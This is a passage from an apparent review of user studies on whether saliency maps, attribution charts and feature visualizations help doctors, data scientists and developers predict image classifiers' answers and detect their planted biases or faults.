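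Calculations in the same paper suggest why people might hesitate. The researchers called a network faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time. They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the cue. For SmoothGrad, with a tag on dog photographs as the cue, the faulty network's maps scored 0.76 and the sound network's 0.73. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, where the scores were 0.66 and 0.53.

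A highlighted tag on a dog photograph was weak evidence that the network used the tag, possibly because tags have sharp edges and some attribution methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned. A more direct test is to add the tag to other images and check whether the network's answer changes, as the researchers did to define the fault.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one. On dog photographs without the tag, SmoothGrad maps from the faulty and sound networks differed, with a similarity of 0.41. But an auditor normally has only the maps of the network under review, with no sound network's maps for comparison. When the cue was a blurred background rather than the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew about it.

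*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation at this task. A high score would help auditors only if they could also see by eye how a faulty model's explanations differ from a sound model's.

### Predicting what a network will answer

People can show that they understand a network by finding a planted fault or by predicting its answers to new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested the second ability in 64 people with a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs, and earned a bonus for each right answer. Before predicting, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's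 results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but never for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

People with maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, and people without them 55.1 percent. The difference amounts to less than one photograph out of 14 and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Confidence did not differ between the groups. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3 percent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 percent.

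The paper gives accuracy separately for the network's successes and errors, once for all participants and once, apparently, for those with maps. If that reading is correct and the groups were equal in size, one can work out the rest:

| Network's result | Photographs | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |
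| Detected an animal that was not there | 4 | 45% | 49% |

The whole improvement would then come from photographs the network got wrong. That would suit an audit, although people still predicted those errors less accurately than a coin toss. The researchers caution that their design was not suited to comparing types of result, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly found nothing.

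The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. When participants listed what it was sensitive to, local features such as ears, legs or outlines made up 83.9 percent of the items named by those who had seen maps, compared with 54.6 percent for those who had not. People without maps more often mentioned color or background. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect a network but have no single location to highlight. Maps also showed very little when the network had missed an animal, since they cannot highlight evidence that is absent.

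Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested a different version of the task. They showed 150 online workers images that a network had misclassified, gave them the correct labels, and asked them to pick the wrong label the network had given. Workers who saw maps were about 10 percent less accurate on average. According to Müller, maps lowered accuracy when the network's error came from confusing similar-looking objects or from something in the background. Maps had no effect when the network had labeled a different object in the picture or had used only part of the right one.

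Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, help explain the conflicting results. They ran three experiments with 1,150 people in total, and the basic task was always to predict a network's answers. What people had to understand about the network was different each time:

- In one experiment, the network had a bias. Maps helped people predict its answers.
- In another, the network correctly distinguished two very similar types of leaves. Maps helped people learn what it was looking at.
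- In the third, the network often confused two similar species of fox. Maps did not help.

The pattern fits Müller's point that maps show where a network's evidence lies but not how the network uses it. If the network relies on the background, the map shows that. If the network has to tell one fox from another, the map probably highlights the fox whether the answer is right or wrong. Colin and colleagues also tested highlights that depended only on the image, not the network. People who saw these did worse than people who saw no highlights, so the benefit of the real maps came from information about the network and not simply from having something to look at.

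The rule that maps help when the error has a location has exceptions. Shen and Huang's workers did worse with maps when something in the background had caused the network's error, even though a map should expose that kind of error. However, they had to name the label the network had chosen, and a map that highlights the grass does not show which of many labels the grass led the network to choose.

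### Checking whether an answer is right

Many people who use saliency maps only want to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this decision with 320 laypeople in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and said whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a method called extremal perturbation, or the three most similar training images with the same label. Another group saw a map that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

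One experiment used ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and the other used images of 120 dog breeds. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the images slightly to fool the network.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
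| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, none of the maps made much difference on ImageNet, and the map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. Such highlights had been harmful in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the label, which people can often check by looking at the photograph. Laypeople could not easily label the altered dog images themselves, and any explanation tended to make them accept the network's wrong answers.

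The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy for unaltered images, weighting each kind by how often it occurs in the original collections. On ImageNet, people with only the label and confidence score then reached 84.8 percent, and the heatmaps added between two and four points. The heatmap that did not depend on the classifier also helped, so at least some of the gain probably came from directing people to the object. On dog breeds, the similar training images went from one of the worst aids to the best, with 82.9 percent accuracy.

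The researchers also compared people with a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough. The rule was right 80.8 percent of the time on ImageNet, less often than people with any of the aids, and 81.1 percent of the time on dog breeds, more often than people with heatmaps. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because the network, ResNet-34, got only 73 percent of ImageNet images right. With a more accurate network, people have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

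*HIVE* (2021) reports a similar weakness from studies with nearly 1,000 people. The studies tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, two of which justify an answer by comparing parts of the image with typical examples. The explanations made people trust the networks even when the predictions were wrong, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which were right. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the studies' design for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding how much each example had counted. The second criticism applies only to the networks that compare parts, so it does not affect the Grad-CAM result.

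### Sixty-eight studies together

Müller's review, which covers research up to February 2024, includes most of these experiments. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without them. Saliency maps had a benefit in 55.3 percent of the 47, a negative effect in 29.8 percent, and no effect in 70.2 percent, with some studies counted in more than one category.

These figures add up to 155 percent because most experiments test several conditions or measure several things. If maps help people spot a network's errors, make no difference to how often they recognize its right answers, and slow them down, the study counts as a benefit, a null effect and a negative effect. Of the 47 studies, 26 found at least one benefit, 14 found at least one negative effect and 33 found at least one null effect, which makes 73 entries.

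Saliency maps brought no benefit in any condition in 21 of the 47 studies, and did no harm in any condition in 33. These counts do not measure the size of the effects, and a study with many conditions has more chances to fall into every category. Only 52.9 percent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed, so some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages and puts more weight on how results vary with the task.

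| What people had to do | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Detect a bias or bug in the network | Helpful |
| Learn how the network correctly tells similar classes apart | Helpful, in two publications |
| Understand why the network confuses similar classes | Not helpful, sometimes harmful |
| Classify an image with the network's help | Rarely helpful |
| Learn to classify new categories, with maps as feedback | Helpful, in two publications |

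The effect of maps also depended on whether the network was right, but in opposite ways for the two kinds of task. When people were asked about the network, maps helped mostly when its answer was wrong, perhaps because they reminded people that a network can fail on an image that looks easy. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment with maps and example images. When people had to classify the image themselves, maps helped only when the network was right, because a map for a wrong answer highlights the wrong evidence.

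Bias detection is the table's most encouraging row for auditors, but the evidence is less uniform than the table suggests. It includes the two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, who drew the opposite conclusion from their own data, and interviews with developers, which have no comparison group. Müller also lists the caption experiment among the risks. In several of the successes, the researchers had chosen a conspicuous fault because a map could show it, whereas auditors face faults that nobody has selected this way. Few participants resembled auditors, since only 5.9 percent of the studies involved AI experts.

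Müller found that people performed better when a display combined a saliency map with information about what the network had recognized in the highlighted area, such as similar images or concept scores, than with a map alone. Many of the studies behind this finding were meant to showcase a new method, so the combinations might have less of an advantage in a neutral comparison.

### How much the choice of map matters

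Müller concludes that the visual design of a saliency map has a small effect on performance, but this conclusion rests on only two studies. Yang and colleagues compared a JET overlay with a blur and found no difference. Famiglini and colleagues found that coloring and level of detail each affected radiologists' accuracy at only one level of expertise.

Studies that tampered with the maps suggest a reason for small effects. Chu and colleagues had people guess ages from photographs of faces and found that they did equally well with normal and distorted maps. If even a misleading map makes no difference, a new colormap is unlikely to. This result reflects the task more than the design of the maps, because people already knew where to look on a face and their difficulty was turning wrinkles into a number. Müller points out that misplaced highlights do reduce performance when people must find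 something, such as a defect in a product. Searching a map for signs of a shortcut is closer to that task.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three types of map that differ in both scores and appearance. Grad-CAM produces soft colored areas, guided backpropagation traces edges, and LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the output changes, marks whole segments. Each of the 166 participants, all of whom had degrees in information or communication technology, saw one type. For each of 12 classes, they looked at three images with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted its success on six more images.

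| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on automatic metrics | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM and made fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on the automatic metrics, which measure qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness without involving people.

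The experiment had no group without maps, so it can show that people did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with the alternatives, but not that Grad-CAM helped them. People with Grad-CAM correctly predicted whether the network would succeed 63 percent of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right as often as the network was, which could be more or less than 63 percent.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether the metrics could replace user studies by checking if people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well. For two metrics, the removal test of faithfulness and the measure of how much of the highlighting lies on the object, every significant link was in the expected direction. For other metrics, the link was often in the opposite direction. People did worse, for example, with LIME maps that scored better on a second test of faithfulness, which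 adds pixels instead of removing them. All these results come from the same 12 classes, and the statistical model accounts for differences between people but not for other differences between classes, so the significant links may not hold for new classes.

Nguyen and colleagues had also found only weak links between how well saliency maps coincided with the labeled object and how accurate people were. The correlation was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero otherwise.

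User satisfaction gave no reason to prefer any of the three methods. Guided backpropagation won the most metrics, but its maps did not change at all in the 2018 randomization test.

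## Studies of clinicians and machine-learning practitioners

Many participants in the experiments so far were laypeople, who may misread a saliency map because they know little about the images or about neural networks. If doctors' knowledge of the images or practitioners' knowledge of networks protected them from misleading displays, an organization could avoid many errors by choosing the right auditors. So far, medical expertise has offered little protection. Experience with machine learning seems to help more, but the evidence is thin.

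### Heatmaps for sick and healthy patients

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy in 1,796 retina photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The doctors worked unaided, with a network's suggested grades, or with its grades and a heatmap. The heatmaps made them less accurate on patients without retinopathy. Those patients should get the lowest grade, so the errors were all overdiagnoses.

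The way software draws heatmaps may have contributed. If the software normalizes each map separately, the highest score in a healthy eye gets the same color as the highest score in a diseased one. A doctor who sees a bright spot on a healthy eye's map may look for a lesion that isn't there.

The heatmaps helped doctors grade diseased eyes. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the study, reports results for nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. For patients with the disease, doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5 percent of the time on their own, 56.9 percent with the network's grades, and 61.5 percent with both grades and heatmaps. The network alone was correct 57.5 percent of the time. Most of the doctors' improvement came from seeing the network's grade. In most cases the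 heatmap added nothing, but it helped when the photograph was poor, when the network was unsure about a diseased eye, and when the eye had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how many of the screened patients have the disease. If 80 percent are healthy, the heatmaps' gain of 4.6 points on the other 20 percent would raise overall accuracy by 0.92 points, and a loss of 1.15 points on healthy patients would cancel that gain. A clinic might still accept the trade, because missing the disease can be worse than a false alarm.

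Assistance also made the doctors more confident and slower. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of the field, they sped up again as they got used to the system.

Heatmaps had nearly the opposite effect in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for those who saw only the network's output. Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that people judge correctly. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the diseased cases, so the difference must come from the healthy ones, where accuracy works out to about 77 percent with heatmaps and 68 percent without.

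Perhaps radiologists could see that a highlighted spot contained no lesion, whereas the tiny marks of early retinopathy are harder to rule out. The two experiments also used different networks and images, so this is only one possible explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes another experiment, in which a visualization had almost no effect on accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a network's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the map always came last, some of it could be due to practice or another look at the scan. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 percent) as having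 a low risk of bias.

### A biased network with an obvious heatmap

An explanation should be most valuable when a network has learned something it shouldn't have. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The researchers trained some networks to be biased, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. One network predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

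According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, each clinician assessed nine vignettes, each giving a patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. For each one, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two vignettes came without AI, six with a network's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

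Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The networks changed their accuracy by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased network | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps' benefit with the biased networks was 2.3 points (the slight difference is due to rounding) and was not statistically significant. Even if the benefit was real, it made up for only about a fifth of the loss. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians more often diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

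This is close to the test missing from the experiments on drawing, because the researchers planted a fault and made sure people could see it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps were meant to be obvious and that the team had expected clinicians to stop relying on the biased predictions. A better colormap could hardly have made a highlighted collarbone easier to notice, so if clinicians looked at the map at all, the problem must have been what they concluded from it.

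The clinicians could have gone wrong in several ways. Some may have ignored the map and read only the prediction. Others may have noticed the highlighted bones but assumed the network had found something meaningful there. Some may also have distrusted the network but still diagnosed pneumonia because the symptoms seemed to fit. These errors would call for different remedies, but the accuracy figures don't show which ones occurred.

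The participants were also younger than average and included clinicians who decide on treatment but no radiologists, who might have reacted differently to a map that highlighted an area outside the lungs.

### Boxes, example images and written reasoning

A randomized experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays accompanied by diagnostic advice. Radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations, but participants were told the advice came from an AI system. The advice was wrong in two cases. Half of the doctors saw local explanations, which marked the important regions of the X-ray with boxes. The others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

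| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Doctors were clearly more accurate with boxes when the advice was correct. The difference was not significant when the advice was wrong, but only 429 judgments involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Doctors also followed the advice more quickly with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers called "reliance without verification". This is a plausible, though not reassuring, explanation for the higher accuracy with correct advice.

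The doctors did not seem to notice the influence. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two formats, so asking them which format they found more useful would have been a poor way to choose one.

The effect of the boxes depended on specialist training. When the advice was correct, the boxes helped nonradiologists only if the system reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The reason is hard to determine because the researchers also made the boxes more precise when confidence was high. The study also had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the boxes improved decisions or the example images made them worse.

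Recent work has extended these comparisons to language models, which can explain a diagnosis in writing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work alone or with one of three formats: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that doctors performed best with step-by-step reasoning. The list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors routinely use such lists. As with the rainbow colors doctors preferred for pictures of arteries, the familiar format was not the best one.

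*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested a network whose structure is meant to make its reasoning visible, and found that it helped clinicians screen for early diabetic retinopathy. The researchers chose the images so that two thirds showed the disease and the network was right on 75 percent. This gave clinicians many errors to catch, but an ordinary screening program would have a much higher proportion of healthy eyes, the cases where Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps caused problems.

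Studies that measure trust tend to report more favorable results than those that measure accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed regions a network had outlined on spine scans, with or without a display of its uncertainty. The display raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Among the most junior doctors, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. A display of uncertainty should lower trust in some cases, so an average increase does not show that doctors trusted the right outlines more.

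### Data scientists reading attribution charts

People who build models should be more skeptical of visualizations that explain them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with data scientists and two widely used tools. One displays a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or education. The other plots SHAP attribution scores for a model made of decision trees. Neither model was a neural network and the data were in a table instead of images, but the data scientists still had to work out from a chart what had influenced a prediction.

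The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often encountered. They then built these problems into a task about predicting people's incomes from 1994 census data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average, which produced a suspicious spike at that age. They watched 11 data scientists work on the task, each with one of the tools.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
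|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. This figure is generous, because the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They also came close to pointing out the two problems that most participants noticed, for instance by asking whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The 11 participants noticed the four problems in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

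Their confidence was much higher than this record justified. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular. But two participants largely stopped using the tools, one because it was unclear how the software calculated the scores.

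Some of the charts had axes with different ranges, so bars of the same length stood for different amounts. One participant called this a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many others did not notice and misjudged how much each input had contributed. This is direct evidence that inconsistent scales can mislead professionals, at least in bar charts. Separately normalized saliency maps can lead to the same mistake, and they usually have no axis to show that their scales differ.

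Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Half saw the real charts, and the other half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important and vice versa. The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they paid some attention to the content. But people who saw the false charts found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, 18.3 percent thought the model was not ready and 14.2 percent were neutral, so about two thirds considered it ready.

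Some people gave sensible explanations for the false charts. One said that a college education, a full-time job and marriage naturally pointed to a high income. Checking whether a saliency map highlights what a person would have looked at relies on similar reasoning. That check won't expose many faults when almost any input can be made to sound relevant.

People using the additive model read their charts more accurately, felt more confident and found the task less demanding than people using SHAP. The two tools differed in both the model and the charts they showed, so either difference, or both, could explain these results.

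### Developers looking for faults in an image classifier

The most favorable evidence comes from Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They watched 18 machine-learning practitioners examine a neural network that classified ten species of birds. The researchers had planted several faults through their choice of training photographs. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the network learned to recognize the woodpecker by the cactus. All the pine grosbeaks were red males, so the network performed poorly on the yellow females.

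Participants used a program that first showed a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistook each species for every other. When they clicked on a cell, the program showed the corresponding photographs with saliency maps, along with written statistics such as the share of woodpecker images in which the network had used a cactus to make its prediction.

About two thirds of the participants found faults. On average, they identified 3.5 faults and a way to correct each one, and one experienced participant found seven. These figures leave out three experts who did not think that looking at the network's features was the right way to find faults. They also include some prompted discoveries, because the researchers brought up four specific failures toward the end of each session.

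Many participants used saliency maps to form and test hypotheses. When they noticed a highlighted cactus, for example, they guessed that the network relied on it, then checked the guess against more maps or the written statistics. In one case, the statistics indicated that the network recognized pine grosbeaks by their red color. The network had also mistaken a single American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak, and the map and photograph of that bird suggested that it did so because the lighting made part of the goldfinch look red. Participants could not have learned this from the statistics, which did not record brightness.

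In earlier interviews with fewer types of explanation, most practitioners did not check their guesses. Balayn and colleagues think the variety of displays in the later study encouraged practitioners to check theirs. That is plausible, but the interviews used descriptions and examples instead of a working program, and the later study had no control group.

The participants also made errors that a less interactive display might have made worse. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified photograph was a good reason for the answer. Others formed a theory from a few images and proposed a correction without testing it. One person decided early that the network relied too much on color, looked at other species to confirm this, and stopped searching for more specific faults. Researchers call this confirmation bias, but one case cannot show how common it is among developers.

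Participants had the most trouble finding faults that still produced correct answers. For example, a network that recognizes a woodpecker by the cactus in the photograph will correctly classify every test image with a cactus but fail when the bird is somewhere else. Participants mostly started from errors in the confusion matrix and rarely considered whether the network might be right for the wrong reason unless the researchers hinted at it. Some discovered such faults by accident because the program showed correctly classified photographs next to the errors. An audit display could show both by default.

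### Which kind of experience helps

Doctors, data scientists and developers differ in what they know, and experience in one area does not seem to carry over to another. Clinicians know that pneumonia is not in the collarbones, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment may not have known what a highlighted collarbone implies about a network. The neuroimaging experts who trusted brain scans more when they were shown in rainbow colors had a similar gap in their knowledge. In the bird study, practitioners who knew machine learning but not birds had trouble naming what the maps highlighted and turned to the written descriptions.

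Experience with the right kind of system seems to help. In the bird study, people who had worked on image networks found more of the planted faults, and those who found one or none often did not know where to start. More experienced data scientists were also less easily fooled by Kaur and colleagues' false charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists and found that novices were driven by curiosity, while experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency.

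But caution can also keep people from using unfamiliar tools. In the bird study, most of the experienced practitioners stuck to saliency maps, which they already knew, while less experienced people moved more freely between maps and statistics. An audit team might benefit from including both groups, although none of these studies tested teams.

None of this proves that training would help, because experienced people differ from beginners in many ways and neither study assigned some participants to training and others to none. Kaur and colleagues gave all their participants a standard tutorial, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed afterward. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a somewhat better result with ten practitioners. Most of them used a new explanation tool successfully but struggled with background concepts, such as how likely each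 answer was before looking at the evidence. The researchers recommend treating a well-designed tutorial as part of the tool, even for experts. A useful tutorial for auditors would probably include practice on networks with known faults, so that they learn what a fault looks like in the display they are using and how many they miss.

### Diagnosing a patient and judging a network

Müller calls a doctor's task image-focused and an auditor's task AI-focused. A doctor uses the network as one source of advice in diagnosing a patient, while an auditor uses the patient's X-ray as one test case in looking for faults in the network. The appropriate reaction to the same heatmap can therefore differ between doctors and auditors.

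| | Doctor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this patient have? | Does the network work as it should? |
| Other evidence | Symptoms, test results, examination | Training data, error rates, tests on altered images |
| Response to a highlighted collarbone | Give the prediction less weight | Check whether the network relies on bones in other images |
| Typical mistake | A wrong diagnosis | Approving a faulty network |

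A doctor can diagnose patients well without understanding the network, by relying on other evidence about them. Auditors don't need to be able to diagnose anyone if someone supplies the correct diagnoses, and they can look at hundreds of images and notice that the highlight keeps landing on bones. Each clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw only six vignettes with a network's predictions and had to make a diagnosis in each, which left little opportunity to notice a pattern.

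The clinical results are therefore weak evidence of how many faults auditors would catch. They are better evidence of whether people who use a network will notice its faults during everyday work, as regulators have hoped. The University of Michigan links its findings to US Food and Drug Administration guidance that asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. If clinicians overlook an obvious bias while treating patients, someone has to look for it before the hospital starts using the network.

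Some findings about doctors probably carry over to auditors. An auditor who checks single predictions, for example to estimate how often a network is wrong, is doing something close to a doctor's task, and quickly agreeing with whatever a box highlights would be a problem there too. An auditor who expects faults may also see one in every bright spot, just as some eye doctors apparently saw disease in healthy images.

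The methods of these studies limit how far their findings apply in hospitals. Because vignette experiments assign people to displays at random, a difference between groups most likely comes from the display. But the experiments leave out much of what happens in a hospital. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which used invented patients, notes that clinicians normally see signs of distress, changes in the skin and unusual responses. It also suggests that some participants may have rushed through the questionnaire. Doctors might rely less on a network when they have richer evidence at the bedside and more when they are short of time, and a vignette cannot show which effect is stronger.

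Observing practitioners at work reveals habits that an accuracy score would hide, such as starting from visible errors or trusting a tool because it is popular. But observation is a poor way to measure how common these habits are. With 11 data scientists, one person changes a detection rate by nine percentage points, and people may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching. The survey of 197 data scientists gives more reliable numbers, but participants saw prepared results and could not explore the data themselves, as a careful auditor normally would to follow up a suspicion.

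Jabbour's experiment could test auditing if, after the last vignette, the researchers asked clinicians whether the hospital should keep using the network, and why. A clinician who answered "no, it is looking at the bones" would have succeeded as an auditor, even if all their diagnoses were wrong.

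## Tests of displays that show what a feature responds to

A saliency map explains a network's answer to a single input. Auditors may also want to know what the network detects in general, for example whether some part of it responds to threats of violence. To find out, they look at features, which are units or directions inside the network that respond to some pattern in the input. A feature's activation measures how strongly it responds but doesn't identify the pattern, so software shows images or texts that produce high activations, and the auditor has to work out what they have in common.

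Three kinds of display are common, and each depends on choices about what to show:

- **Synthetic images.** A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the feature's activation. The plain version of this method gives noisy pictures, so designers add penalties that favor natural-looking or varied images, and they decide when the program stops.
- **Lists of the strongest examples.** A program runs a collection of photographs or texts through the network, sorts them by activation and shows the top few. The designer chooses the collection, the number of examples and how much of each text to show.
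- **Two-dimensional maps.** A program draws each input, or each feature, as a dot and tries to put similar ones close together. The designer chooses the method and its settings.

Many features on current dashboards come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct one layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero for any given input. Each number on the list is a feature. Ideally, a feature stands for a single recognizable pattern, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) turned the 768 activations in one layer of a news classifier into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active for any one word or word fragment.

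### Predicting a feature's response from images

Synthetic images were popular for years before anyone measured whether they help people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a feature strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the feature strongly.

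The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with real photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With real photographs, they also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often sure of them. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images, as most auditors do. Advocates had also claimed that synthetic images show more precisely what a feature responds to because they don't have to look like anything real. If so, people should have been able to apply what they learned from synthetic images to photographs.

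A second experiment with 23 people varied how many reference images the display contained:

| Reference images | One strong image | Nine strong and nine weak images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73% | 91% |
| Synthetic images | 64% | 72% |

The features were the same in every condition, so this is good evidence that which examples are shown affects how well people understand a feature. Adding examples helped much more with photographs than with synthetic images. People familiar with neural networks did not do significantly better than laypeople, although a study this size could have missed a modest difference. Experience seemed to help in the study of developers looking for faults in a bird classifier, but they had to decide where to look, while these participants only had to match images.

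People can match images without knowing which part of an image matters. A feature that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' faces could be activated most strongly by nearly the same photographs. Synthetic images should help, since they can show an eye without a face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by making two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a feature and covering a square of each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that still activated the feature more.

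Online participants answered 60 percent of questions correctly without reference images and 67 percent with synthetic ones. Real photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66 to 67 percent. Each person answered 18 questions, so reference images of any kind added about one correct answer. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given 63 percent without any knowledge of the feature. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, the squares covering part of each copy were all the same size and may have been too crude to separate an eye from a face.

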